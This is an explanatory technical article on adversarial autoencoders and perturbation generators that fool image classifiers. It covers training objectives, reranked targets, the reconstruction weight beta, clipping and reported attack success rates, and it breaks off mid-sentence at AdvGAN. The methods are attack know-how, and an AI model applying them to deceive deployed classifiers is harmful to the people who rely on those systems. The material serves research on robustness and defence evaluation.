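# Adversarial autoencoders that reconstruct an input while fooling a target classifier

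## Background: adversarial examples and autoencoders

An adversarial autoencoder is a neural network that takes an input, usually an image, and outputs a rebuilt copy that stays close to the original but that a second network, a classifier, labels wrongly. Baluja and Fischer introduced the design at Google in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). They use the term adversarial transformation network (ATN) for any network that turns ordinary inputs into inputs a classifier gets wrong. They describe two types of ATN, the adversarial autoencoder, which rebuilds the whole input, and a network that outputs only a change to add to the original. The adversarial autoencoder combines two older lines of research, one on inputs that mislead classifiers and one on networks that compress and rebuild data.

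### Misleading a classifier

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), which we can assume lie between 0 and 1. The classifier $f$ maps $x$ to a second list, $f(x)$, with one entry per class. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into entries between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore treat $f(x)$ as a vector of probabilities and take the class with the largest entry as the label $C(x)$. The vector also ranks the other classes. For a handwritten 3, a digit classifier might rank 8 second and 5 third, and an attacker can try to preserve that ranking or ignore it.

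Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. They altered photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered photograph they displayed an ostrich. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged about 0.0065 over 64 such images, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

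An attack of this kind comes in two forms. In the untargeted form any wrong label will do, and the attacker looks for the closest input $x^*$ whose label differs:

$$\min_{x^*} \; L(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x^*) \neq C(x).$$

In the targeted form the attacker picks a wrong label $t$, the target class, in advance:

$$\min_{x^*} \; L(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x^*) = t.$$

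In both, $L$ measures distance and $x^*$ must remain a valid image, with every pixel in range. Baluja and Fischer compare the new label with the classifier's original prediction, as above. Carlini and Wagner compare it with the correct label, which matters when the classifier was already wrong. If a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label doesn't have to change a fifth of the images at all. The choice of $t$ also affects the difficulty, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target class, the easiest one and the hardest one. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to.

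The attacker must also choose how to measure distance. The $L_2$ distance is Euclidean distance and can stay small when many pixels change a little. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these matches human perception perfectly. Many attacks set an upper limit $\epsilon$ on the distance, called the perturbation budget, and disrupt the classifier as much as they can within that limit instead of minimising the distance.

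Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) propose an explanation based on a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with $n$, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Random noise mostly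 cancels out in the same sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for this explanation to apply to them too.

### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the target classifier's architecture and weights, and so can compute how each pixel affects its output. An attacker in the black-box setting knows neither, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still divides attacks on deployed classifiers this way, and covers transfer under a separate heading.

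An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. A black-box attacker can therefore train or obtain a surrogate, a model whose internals are fully available, attack that, and send the results to the real target. Carlini and Wagner cite this route as a reason that assuming white-box access is realistic when testing a defence.

How often adversarial examples transfer between networks varies a lot. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two small networks on the first half and a third on the second, then altered test images just enough to fool the first network every time. The same images fooled the second network, which had different layer sizes, 26.2% of the time. They fooled the third only 5.9% of the time, against a little over 2% for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers increased the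 size of the changes from roughly 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3% errors. Adversarial examples therefore do transfer, but an attacker may have to make visibly larger changes. These figures also count any wrong label as a success. The experiment didn't measure how often a *chosen* wrong label transfers, which is a stricter test.

### Attacking one image at a time, or training a network to do it

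Most attacks of the period solved the problem afresh for each image and differed mainly in how much computation they used. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. It computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$. In its targeted form, $x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x,t))$, where the loss is small when the classifier favours $t$. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. The untargeted version instead steps up the loss for the true label; at $\epsilon = 0.25$ it raised a shallow digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. An iterative variant takes many smaller steps and clips the result so that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, which Carlini and Wagner report gives better results than the single step. Szegedy and colleagues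 use more computation to run a full optimisation. They replace the requirement that the classifier output $t$ with a penalty, and minimise $c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert + \mathrm{loss}(x', t)$ over valid images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that no particular value of $c$ guarantees an image that fools the classifier, so the attack has to solve the problem again for each value of $c$ it tries.

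The extra computation can change whether a defence appears to work. Defensive distillation, which retrains a classifier on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger optimisation attacks then succeeded against the same defence on 100% of images. The failure of a weak attack is therefore little evidence that a classifier is robust, and evaluation is still a problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that attack algorithms have advanced faster than the methods for assessing them. *Position* (2025), an essay mainly about language models, says that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of robustness to small perturbations, often because of loose evaluation.

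Baluja and Fischer proposed training a network $g$ once so that $g(x)$ is an adversarial example, instead of running a new search for each image. After training, an attack takes a single forward pass through $g$ and needs no gradients or further access to the target classifier. This is faster than even the fast gradient sign method, provided that $g$ isn't much larger than the classifier.

Baluja and Fischer compare their method to artistic style transfer. Gatys and colleagues redrew photographs in the style of a painting by freezing a trained network and running gradient descent on the pixels, a slow procedure that had to be repeated for every picture. Ulyanov and colleagues then trained a separate network to approximate the result in one forward pass. Baluja and Fischer do the same for adversarial examples, with the target classifier as the frozen network.

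A trained network only approximates the result of optimising each image separately. An optimiser can keep adjusting a difficult image until the label changes, but the network applies one fixed set of weights to all images. Its output may not fool the classifier, and the only way to check is to run the classifier. In the white-box version that Baluja and Fischer study, the attacker also needs gradients through the target classifier at every step of training $g$, though not after training.

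### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, define it by two functions: an encoder $A$, which maps an input of $n$ numbers to a code of $p$ numbers, and a decoder $B$, which maps the code back to $n$ numbers. Training looks for the pair that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, B(A(x)))\big],$$

the average over the data of a reconstruction loss $\Delta$, typically the Euclidean distance between input and output or its square. No labels come into it. Usually $p$ is smaller than $n$, which forms a bottleneck. If a digit of 784 pixels has to pass through a code of, say, 30 numbers, the network can't carry every pixel across separately and has to exploit regularities in how digits look. That is the usual point of the exercise: people want the code, for compression or as input to some other model,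 and the reconstruction is a way of making the code informative.

Without a bottleneck, an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction loss with a useless code that just repeats the input. If the code is at least as wide as the input, the network can pass each pixel to its own code unit and back again. *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes how some weights become one (or a multiple of one) and the rest become zero, so that the network memorises how to copy. A bottleneck doesn't entirely rule out useless solutions. Bank and colleagues note that even a code of a single number can overfit if the encoder and decoder are powerful enough to give each training example its own index.

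So researchers add something to the training problem that makes copying costly. The simplest addition is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, which Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, write (in the notation above) as

$$\sum_{x} \Delta(x, B(A(x))) + \lambda \sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A toy case shows what this does. Let the input be a single number, let the encoder multiply it by $w$ and the decoder multiply by $w$ again, so that the output is $w^2 x$ and exact copying means $w^2 = 1$. With squared error, and with $S$ for the sum of $x^2$ over the training set, the total is $S(1 - w^2)^2 + \lambda w^2$. Its minimum lies at $w^2 = 1 - \lambda/(2S)$, or at zero if $S$ is below $\lambda/2$. The network therefore never copies exactly. It comes close for a feature with large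 values and drops a feature whose values are too small to justify the weight.

The other common remedy is noise. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$, for instance $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and has to return the clean original:

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\Delta(x, B(A(\tilde{x})))\big].$$

A network that copies its noisy input also reproduces the noise, so its squared error is $\sigma^2$ per pixel on average. To do better, it has to learn what clean images look like. Rifai and colleagues show that, for squared error, adding small Gaussian noise to the input has approximately the same effect as penalizing the reconstruction's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

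Baluja and Fischer name weight decay and added noise as the regularisers of a standard autoencoder, and they use the target classifier as the regulariser instead. Their loss adds to the reconstruction term a second term that is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Copying the input exactly is then no longer a perfect solution, because it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. The classifier term differs in purpose from the older regularisers, since weight decay and noise are meant to produce a better code and an attacker cares only about the output image. It also trains the network to produce small perturbations, which noise training teaches a network to ignore.

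*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) had already used the name "adversarial autoencoder" for a different model. That model trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the autoencoder's hidden codes from random samples of a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian, and trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. After training, the decoder can turn a random sample from that distribution into a new image. The model does not attack a classifier. It is better known than Baluja and Fischer's network, and the tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) uses the name for it. In what follows, "adversarial autoencoder" means Baluja and Fischer's network.

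## The training objective: reconstruct the input, change the classifier's answer

Baluja and Fischer train the adversarial autoencoder $g$ by minimising a weighted sum of two losses over a set of inputs $x_i$:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \Big[ \beta\, L_X(g(x_i), x_i) + L_Y(f(g(x_i)), f(x_i)) \Big].$$

$\theta$ denotes the weights of $g$, the only numbers that training changes. The reconstruction loss $L_X$ measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The fooling loss $L_Y$ measures how far the classifier's output on the rebuilt image is from the output the attacker wants. The factor $\beta$ multiplies the reconstruction loss, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the network alter the image more.

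Baluja and Fischer use the $L_2$ distance for $L_X$ because it is simple. Their fooling loss is the $L_2$ distance between $f(g(x))$ and a desired output $r(f(x), t)$, which they build from the classifier's output on the original image and the target class $t$. Because the loss depends on $t$, each trained network can produce only one wrong label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out. An attacker who wants to turn any digit into any other needs ten networks.

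Baluja and Fischer don't specify whether they square these distances. The calculations below use squared distances, as is common in training, and include the unsquared result where it differs.

### One training step

Take an image $x$ of a handwritten 3, with 7 as the target class.

1. The attacker runs $x$ through the frozen classifier and gets $y = f(x)$, which ranks 3 first, then 8, then 5.
2. From $y$ the attacker builds the desired output, with 7 in first place and all the other digits behind it in their old order.
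3. The autoencoder turns $x$ into $x' = g(x)$. Its last layer applies the tanh function, which keeps every pixel in the valid range.
4. The attacker runs $x'$ through the same frozen classifier and gets $f(x')$.
5. The attacker computes both losses and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers their weighted sum.

The last step uses back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a network, one layer at a time. It starts with the derivative of the fooling loss with respect to the classifier's output, then works back through the classifier's layers to find the derivative with respect to each pixel of $x'$. In ordinary training, the same pass also gives the derivatives used to update the classifier's weights. The attacker ignores those and continues back-propagation from the pixels of $x'$ into $g$. The reconstruction loss doesn't involve the classifier, so its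 derivatives pass directly from the pixels into $g$.

Freezing the classifier prevents training from lowering the fooling loss by damaging the classifier, which would have no effect on the copy that someone else is running. Because neither $x$ nor $f$ changes, the attacker can also compute $f(x)$ and the desired output once per image and store them.

Back-propagation needs differentiable activation functions (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*), which not every classifier has. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked a non-differentiable classifier that gives a time series the label of its closest stored example. They trained a small neural network to imitate the classifier's answers and used that network as a surrogate. Baluja and Fischer suggest, but don't try, estimating gradients from a reward for fooling the classifier.

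None of the five steps uses the true label. The desired output depends only on $t$ and the classifier's existing output, so any unlabelled images of the right kind can serve as training data. If the classifier wrongly classifies a badly written 7 as a 1 and the target class is 7, training pushes the classifier's output towards the correct answer, and the fooling loss falls just as it would for a real attack. Counting only real errors therefore requires labels during evaluation. Karim and colleagues use labels this way, counting a success only where the classifier was right before the attack.

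After training, the attacker can run $g$ without the classifier because $\theta$ already encodes what $g$ learned from it. Some variants still require the attacker to run the classifier, or an imitation of it, on every new image. Baluja and Fischer also tried feeding $g$ the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, and Karim and colleagues feed it a gradient of the model under attack.

The notation in the 2017 paper can trip up a reader who wants to implement this. Baluja and Fischer write that the network must add a perturbation such that $r(f(x')) = y'$. They first define $y'$ as $f(x')$, and on that definition the equation holds only if the classifier gives the target class a probability of exactly 1. Later they use $y'$ for the desired output. On that definition a plain copy satisfies the equation, because $x' = x$ makes both sides equal. The condition they intend is

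$$f(x') = r(f(x), t),$$

with reranking applied to the output on the *original* image. Their own formal definition of the fooling loss agrees with this, and so does the restatement in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018).

### Building the desired output

The simplest desired output is one-hot, with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. Baluja and Fischer use reranking instead. They raise the target class to first place, leave the other entries alone, and rescale the list so that it sums to 1:

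$$r_\alpha(y, t)_k = \frac{1}{Z} \begin{cases} \alpha \max_j y_j & \text{if } k = t \\ y_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$Z$ is the sum of the entries before rescaling. The parameter $\alpha$, which must be greater than 1, sets how far the target class's score should exceed that of the class originally ranked first. The experiments use $\alpha = 1.5$.

In a made-up case with three classes, the classifier outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the attacker wants the third class. The largest entry is 0.70, so reranking changes the third to $1.5 \times 0.70 = 1.05$. Dividing the new list (0.70, 0.20, 1.05) by its sum, 1.95, gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The first class has lost nearly half its probability. Reranking therefore changes the other classes' probabilities but preserves their order and ratios, so the first class is still 3.5 times as likely as the second.

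The squared distance from the original output to the reranked one is

$$(0.70-0.36)^2 + (0.20-0.10)^2 + (0.10-0.54)^2 \approx 0.32.$$

For the one-hot output 0, 0, 1 it is $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34$, about four times as much.

A target closer to the classifier's original output should require a smaller change in the image. Softmax outputs are proportional to the exponentials of the raw scores, so raising the third raw score by $\ln(1.05/0.10) \approx 2.35$ and leaving the other two unchanged turns 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 into the reranked output. The label changes at a rise of about 1.95. Pushing the third class to 0.99 would take a rise of about 6.8, and no finite rise takes it to 1. If bigger rises require bigger changes to the pixels, a one-hot target keeps rewarding distortion long after the label has changed. In *Learning to Attack*, the conference version of their paper, Baluja and Fischer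 (2018) aim for these networks to disturb both the input and the classifier's output as little as possible, and reranking fits that aim.

There is a cost, though, which shows up in a line of algebra that isn't in either version. Write $e_t$ for the one-hot output and $m$ for the largest entry of $y$. Then

$$r_\alpha(y,t) - y = s\,(e_t - y), \qquad s = \frac{\alpha m - y_t}{1 + \alpha m - y_t}.$$

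The reranked output lies on the straight line from the original output to the one-hot output, and $\alpha$ only determines how far along. In the example, this fraction $s$ is 0.49. The label changes at 0.375 on the same line, where the first and third classes tie. A network must therefore move its output about 77% of the way to the reranked target to change the label. Three quarters of the way is not enough, though three quarters of the way to the one-hot target easily is. The reranked target requires a smaller change in the output but leaves less room for falling short. A larger $\alpha$ leaves more room but moves the target further from the original output: with $\alpha = 3$, the target is 0.23, 0.07, 0.70, at a squared distance of about 0.60.

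There is thus no evidence yet on whether reranking gives less distorted images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls it the more effective choice, but Baluja and Fischer report no comparison with one-hot targets. Karim and colleagues repeat the argument that a one-hot target gives up both the class order and the chance to reduce distortion by adjusting $\alpha$, but they keep $\alpha$ at 1.5 in every experiment. A fair test would have to tune $\beta$ separately for the two kinds of target and compare success rates at equal distortion. Otherwise the one-hot network may fool the classifier more often but also distort the images more, leaving it unclear which target is better.

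Reranking needs the classifier's full list of probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the winning label has to estimate the rest, which is another reason for the imitation network that Karim and colleagues train. Reranking also doesn't work on raw scores, because multiplying a negative score by 1.5 lowers it. Finally, it changes the desired probabilities even for images that the classifier already assigns to $t$. In the example, if the first class were the target, its desired probability would be 0.78 instead of 0.70. Baluja and Fischer leave such images out when they count successes, since these images need no attack.

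### The fooling loss as a regulariser

In an adversarial autoencoder, the fooling loss replaces weight decay and noise as regularisation. Baluja and Fischer say this in a sentence that is easy to misread. *Adversarial Transform Networks*, Zhang's seminar slides about their paper, lists both the fooling loss and noise as regularisation, but the training objective contains no noise.

Like the older regularisers, the fooling loss penalises exact copying. An adversarial autoencoder that copies its input has a reconstruction loss of zero but still incurs the full fooling loss, which is 0.32 in the three-class example.

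With a squared reconstruction loss, $g$ can do at least slightly better than copying the input exactly, provided the fooling loss has a nonzero gradient there. Suppose $g$ shifts the image by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the fooling loss fastest. The fooling loss falls by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the weighted reconstruction loss grows by only $\beta\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the total loss falls, however large $\beta$ is. When the classifier is almost certain of its answer, its softmax outputs are nearly flat, so such images contribute little to training at first. If the reconstruction loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the weighted loss grows by $\beta\varepsilon$, and a large enough $\beta$ makes exact copying the best choice.

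The objective still allows near-copying, which the attacker wants. The usual formula for weight decay puts the adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the regulariser, whereas here the adjustable weight $\beta$ is on the reconstruction loss. Dividing the whole objective by $\beta$ doesn't move its minimum and puts $1/\beta$ in front of the fooling loss, which acts as the regulariser. The regulariser's strength is therefore $1/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.01$ corresponds to $\lambda = 100$.

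The fooling loss differs from weight decay and noise in what it favours. Weight decay favours small weights and has no connection to any classifier. Noise pushes reconstructions towards typical data. With small Gaussian noise and squared error, training makes the difference between reconstruction and input point towards more probable data. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) summarises this result by Alain and Bengio. The fooling loss pushes reconstructions towards images that a particular classifier assigns to a particular wrong class. This does not make the images more typical, and they may not fool a different classifier.

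An adversarial autoencoder reconstructs its input less well than it could, and the only gain is a wrong label from the classifier. In other autoencoders, reconstructing less well can instead help remove noise. *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data* (2019) demonstrates this with a linear autoencoder that had no limit on its size and learned to copy its input exactly, including the noise. Hiding a random part of the input at each step, and training the autoencoder to reconstruct only that part, kept any value from contributing to its own reconstruction. The autoencoder then reconstructed the noisy data much less well but estimated the clean signal much better.

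An attacker could combine the fooling loss with either of the older regularisers. Baluja and Fischer report no such experiment, so the predictions here are inferred from the formulas. Weight decay penalises all of $g$'s weights, both those that rebuild the image and those that produce the misleading change. At a given $\beta$, it would probably make the reconstruction slightly worse and the attack weaker on the training images. It might still help on new images if the training set is small, because weight decay curbs overfitting.

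To train with noise, the attacker would feed $g$ a noisy image but still compare its output with the clean original and with the desired output for that original. The sensitivity penalty that Rifai and colleagues derive for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is roughly $\sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert^2$, where $J$ collects the derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. A misleading change that varies sharply from one image to the next adds to those derivatives, while a fixed pattern added to every image doesn't. Noise should therefore favour attacks that change similar images in similar ways, with the change fitted less closely to each image.

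The derivation also contains a second term, which scales with the reconstruction error. Rifai and colleagues can neglect it because that error shrinks as an ordinary autoencoder learns. In an adversarial autoencoder the error doesn't shrink to zero, because the attack is the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The noise also affects the fooling loss, through the classifier. Adding noise would therefore be less closely equivalent to penalizing sensitivity.

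### What beta controls

Replacing the classifier with a linear score makes the effect of $\beta$ easy to calculate. The example is an illustration and doesn't come from Baluja and Fischer's paper. Let the score be $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the pixels, and let the attacker want it to rise by $c$. The attacker adds a change $d$ to the image and minimises

$$\beta \lVert d \rVert^2 + (w \cdot d - c)^2.$$

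Any part of $d$ at right angles to $w$ increases the distance and does nothing for the score, so the best change has the form $d = k w$. Write $W = \lVert w \rVert^2$ for the squared length of $w$. The loss becomes $\beta k^2 W + (kW - c)^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $k = c/(\beta + W)$, so the score rises by

$$w \cdot d = c\,\frac{W}{\beta + W}.$$

The fraction is below 1 for every positive $\beta$, so the score always falls short of what the attacker asked for. With $c = 0.5$ and $W = 0.04$:

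| $\beta$ | Rise in the score | Shortfall | Size of the change, $\lVert d \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.44 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 removes most of the shortfall and makes the change about a fifth larger. In Baluja and Fischer's experiments on digits, a smaller $\beta$ also produced more successes but less faithful digits.

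The fraction $W/(\beta+W)$ is familiar from ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates in the same way. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) finds a fraction of the same form in an autoencoder for a single number $x$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared product of the encoder and decoder weights, the best output is $x^2/(x^2+\lambda)$ times the input. That penalty limits the reconstruction, whereas in the adversarial autoencoder the reconstruction loss is what limits the attack.

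If the label changes once the score has risen by 0.45, the attack fails at $\beta = 0.01$ and succeeds at 0.001. If an image needs a rise of 0.495, the attack fails at both values. The attacker can compensate by setting $\alpha$ above 1, which aims past the point where the label changes. How much compensation an image needs depends on $W$, the classifier's sensitivity to that image, but the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be used for the whole training set.

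The same formula gives some reason to doubt that reranking helps. If the score has to rise by $\rho$ to change the label, the smallest sufficient change to the input has size $\rho/\sqrt{W}$. An attacker can produce exactly that change with a modest $c$ and a small $\beta$, or with a large $c$ and a larger $\beta$. So for a single linear score, a nearby target has no advantage over a distant one once the attacker has tuned $\beta$ for each. Any advantage must come from what the example leaves out, such as the curvature of the softmax or the need to use one $\beta$ for many images.

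$\beta$ also doesn't set a useful maximum on the change. In the formula, doubling $c$ doubles $d$, so images that are harder to push across the decision boundary get larger changes. If the attacker minimises the loss exactly for one image, the change does have a limit. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so copying the image gives a loss of at most 2, and the best change can't give a higher loss. This limits $\lVert d \rVert$ to $\sqrt{2/\beta}$, about 14 for $\beta = 0.01$. But the largest possible distance between two images of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, is 28, so a change of 14 could make the digit unrecognisable. At $\beta = 0.001$ the limit exceeds 28 and so rules out no change at all. The limit doesn't apply to a trained network, because training minimises a sum over many images, which can be low even if a few of the changes are very large.

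Unsquared distances can remove the shortfall, but they don't guarantee that the score rises by the full $c$. The loss becomes $\beta \lVert d \rVert + |w \cdot d - c|$. Minimizing it raises the score by $c$ if $\beta$ is below $\sqrt{W}$, which is 0.2 here, but if $\beta$ is above that, the best $d$ is zero and the score doesn't change.

The value of $\beta$ is also hard to interpret without knowing how the losses are computed. Averaging the squared differences over 784 pixels instead of summing them has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 784. Karim and colleagues searched five values from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$ for their time series, a wide range that suggests a value from one problem is a poor guide to the next.

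A soft penalty guarantees neither that the classifier outputs the target class nor that the image stays usefully close to the original. Anyone who needs a firm limit on the change has to impose it separately, and that limit can make the reconstruction loss unnecessary. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes entries to an attack competition with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, drops that loss.

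## Rebuilding the input compared with adding a perturbation

Baluja and Fischer train both of their designs with the same two losses, and the designs differ in what the network outputs. An adversarial autoencoder has to produce every pixel of the result through its layers. A perturbation-only generator, which they call a P-ATN, adds its output $G(x)$ to the original:

$$g(x) = \tanh(x + G(x)).$$

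Apart from the tanh, the two designs can in principle produce the same images. If an autoencoder turns $x$ into $A(x)$, a perturbation-only generator can match it with $G(x) = A(x) - x$. In practice, they differ in what a network of limited size learns easily and in how the attacker can limit the change.

### How the original reaches the output

When a network with small initial weights generates only a perturbation $G(x)$, the perturbation starts near zero and the output $x + G(x)$ starts close to the input. The squared reconstruction loss is nearly flat there, so the first training steps mostly train the network to fool the classifier. An autoencoder with random weights initially turns a photograph into a meaningless image, so it has to learn to reconstruct photographs before it can produce useful adversarial versions of them.

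The autoencoder's layers lose information. One of Baluja and Fischer's architectures begins with the early layers of the target classifier, which reduce a 299-by-299-pixel photograph to a 35-by-35 grid with 192 numbers in each cell. The grid holds 235,200 numbers, modestly fewer than the image's 268,203, but each cell covers a patch more than eight pixels wide. The later layers must reconstruct the position of an edge within that patch from the cell's 192 numbers.

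All of Baluja and Fischer's autoencoders for photographs removed fine detail, which they attribute to downsampling and padding. When a network can't locate an edge exactly, it gets the lowest average squared error by blurring the edge. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an output of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while an output of 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

Baluja and Fischer suggest that the attack benefits from this weakness, because some error around edges is unavoidable and the network can put the misleading signal there. The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. If a pixel has an unavoidable error $e$ that averages zero, and the network adds an unrelated change $d$, the average squared error becomes $\mathbb{E}[e^2] + d^2$. The change adds $d^2$, just as it would in a clear sky. With unsquared distance, a change does add less when there is already some error.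 If the reconstruction is already 10 away from the original, an unrelated change of size 2 increases the distance by only about 0.2. But this reduction is the same wherever in the image the change is made, so it gives no reason to prefer edges. The classifier may instead be more sensitive to changes around edges.

A generator that outputs only a perturbation doesn't have to preserve the input image through its layers, so it can use architectures that would reconstruct the image poorly. Baluja and Fischer built one that compresses the input to 512 numbers and computes all 268,203 output values from them. It learned too slowly as an autoencoder but quickly learned to generate perturbations.

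The printed formula doesn't preserve the original exactly, though. Even if $G(x)$ is zero everywhere, the output is $\tanh(x)$, so a white pixel at 1.0 becomes 0.76. Since tanh outputs run from −1 to 1, that error is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. On the 0 to 255 scale, pixels above about 210 or below about 45 change by more than 10 steps, which is the maximum several later methods allow. $G$ can learn to cancel the error, since $G(x) = \tanh^{-1}(x) - x$ restores the pixel, but no finite value restores a pixel at exactly 1. Replacing the tanh with clipping to the valid range avoids the problem, because clipping leaves $x$ unchanged when $G(x)$ is zero.

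### Rescaling the difference

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, considered both designs for attacks on photographs. They chose to output the difference because it gave them better control over its size. Their generator's raw output is $G(x)$, and they shrink it whenever it exceeds the perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$x' = x + \min\!\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert G(x) \rVert_p}\right) G(x).$$

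The perturbation method fixes the size of the perturbation in either the $L_2$ or the $L_\infty$ norm, then clips pixel values to the valid range. With the size fixed, training uses only the fooling loss, with no reconstruction term or $\beta$. For a targeted attack, this loss compares the classifier's output with a one-hot target instead of a reranked one.

Poursaeed and colleagues object that Baluja and Fischer's 2017 method sets no fixed bound on the change, so people might notice the attack. This objection applies to both of Baluja and Fischer's designs, because the perturbation-only version uses the same soft penalty as the autoencoder. Poursaeed and colleagues also describe the earlier method as limited to targeted attacks. Its experiments cover only targeted attacks, but its definition does not have that limit.

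With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255, their untargeted attack changed the label that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, gave to 98.3% of the 50,000 validation images. The rate depended heavily on the budget, with 85.3% at 7 steps and 99.5% at 13. For targeted attacks at 10 steps, they report an average success rate of 89.1% over ten randomly chosen target classes.

### Clipping a complete image

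Better control is a weaker reason for choosing the difference than it seems, because an attacker can also put a hard limit on a complete image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, do this. Their generator outputs a whole image, and they move each pixel to the nearest value within $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$x' = \min\big(x + \epsilon, \; \max(G(x),\, x - \epsilon)\big).$$

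A final cut-off keeps the result in the valid range. The method also applies the limit during training, before the image reaches the classifier, so the generator learns to fool the classifier with clipped images. The method is a hybrid because the network outputs an image, as an autoencoder does, but the original image determines each pixel's range.

In this hybrid, the generator doesn't have to reconstruct the input. If its value for a pixel is outside the permitted range, clipping sets the pixel to the nearer limit, $x + \epsilon$ or $x - \epsilon$, however far outside the value was. Even if the generator outputs only black and white, the clipped image still closely resembles the input, with almost every pixel moved by exactly $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method also changes pixels by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

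Clipping also blocks some of the gradient during training. Slightly changing a value outside the allowed range doesn't change the clipped pixel, so the gradient for that value is zero. If an untrained generator's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 8% of them would fall within 10/255 of a mid-grey pixel and pass on a gradient. A network that outputs a perturbation doesn't have this problem at first, because its outputs start near zero, inside the range.

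Naseer and colleagues trained strong attacks despite the problem. A generator trained on paintings to fool Inception-v3 changed 99.65% of that classifier's labels on the ImageNet validation images at a budget of 10. At a budget of 7, it changed 97.95%, compared with the 85.3% that Poursaeed and colleagues report.

That difference of nearly 13 points shouldn't be credited to the output form. When Naseer and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, their rate at a budget of 7 fell to 91.0%, so the training images account for about half of the gap. They also use a different fooling loss, which compares the classifier's scores on the altered image with its scores on the original. In a separate test on a classifier that the generator hadn't trained against, this loss gave a rate of 87.0%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary cross-entropy. Isolating the effect of the output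 form would take two generators with the same layers, data, loss and budget.

### Adding a discriminator

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, use the perturbation-only form $x' = x + G(x)$ in a method they call AdvGAN. They add a discriminator, which here learns to tell altered images from real ones. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes, the discriminator is what separates AdvGAN from the earlier P-ATN. The generator minimises

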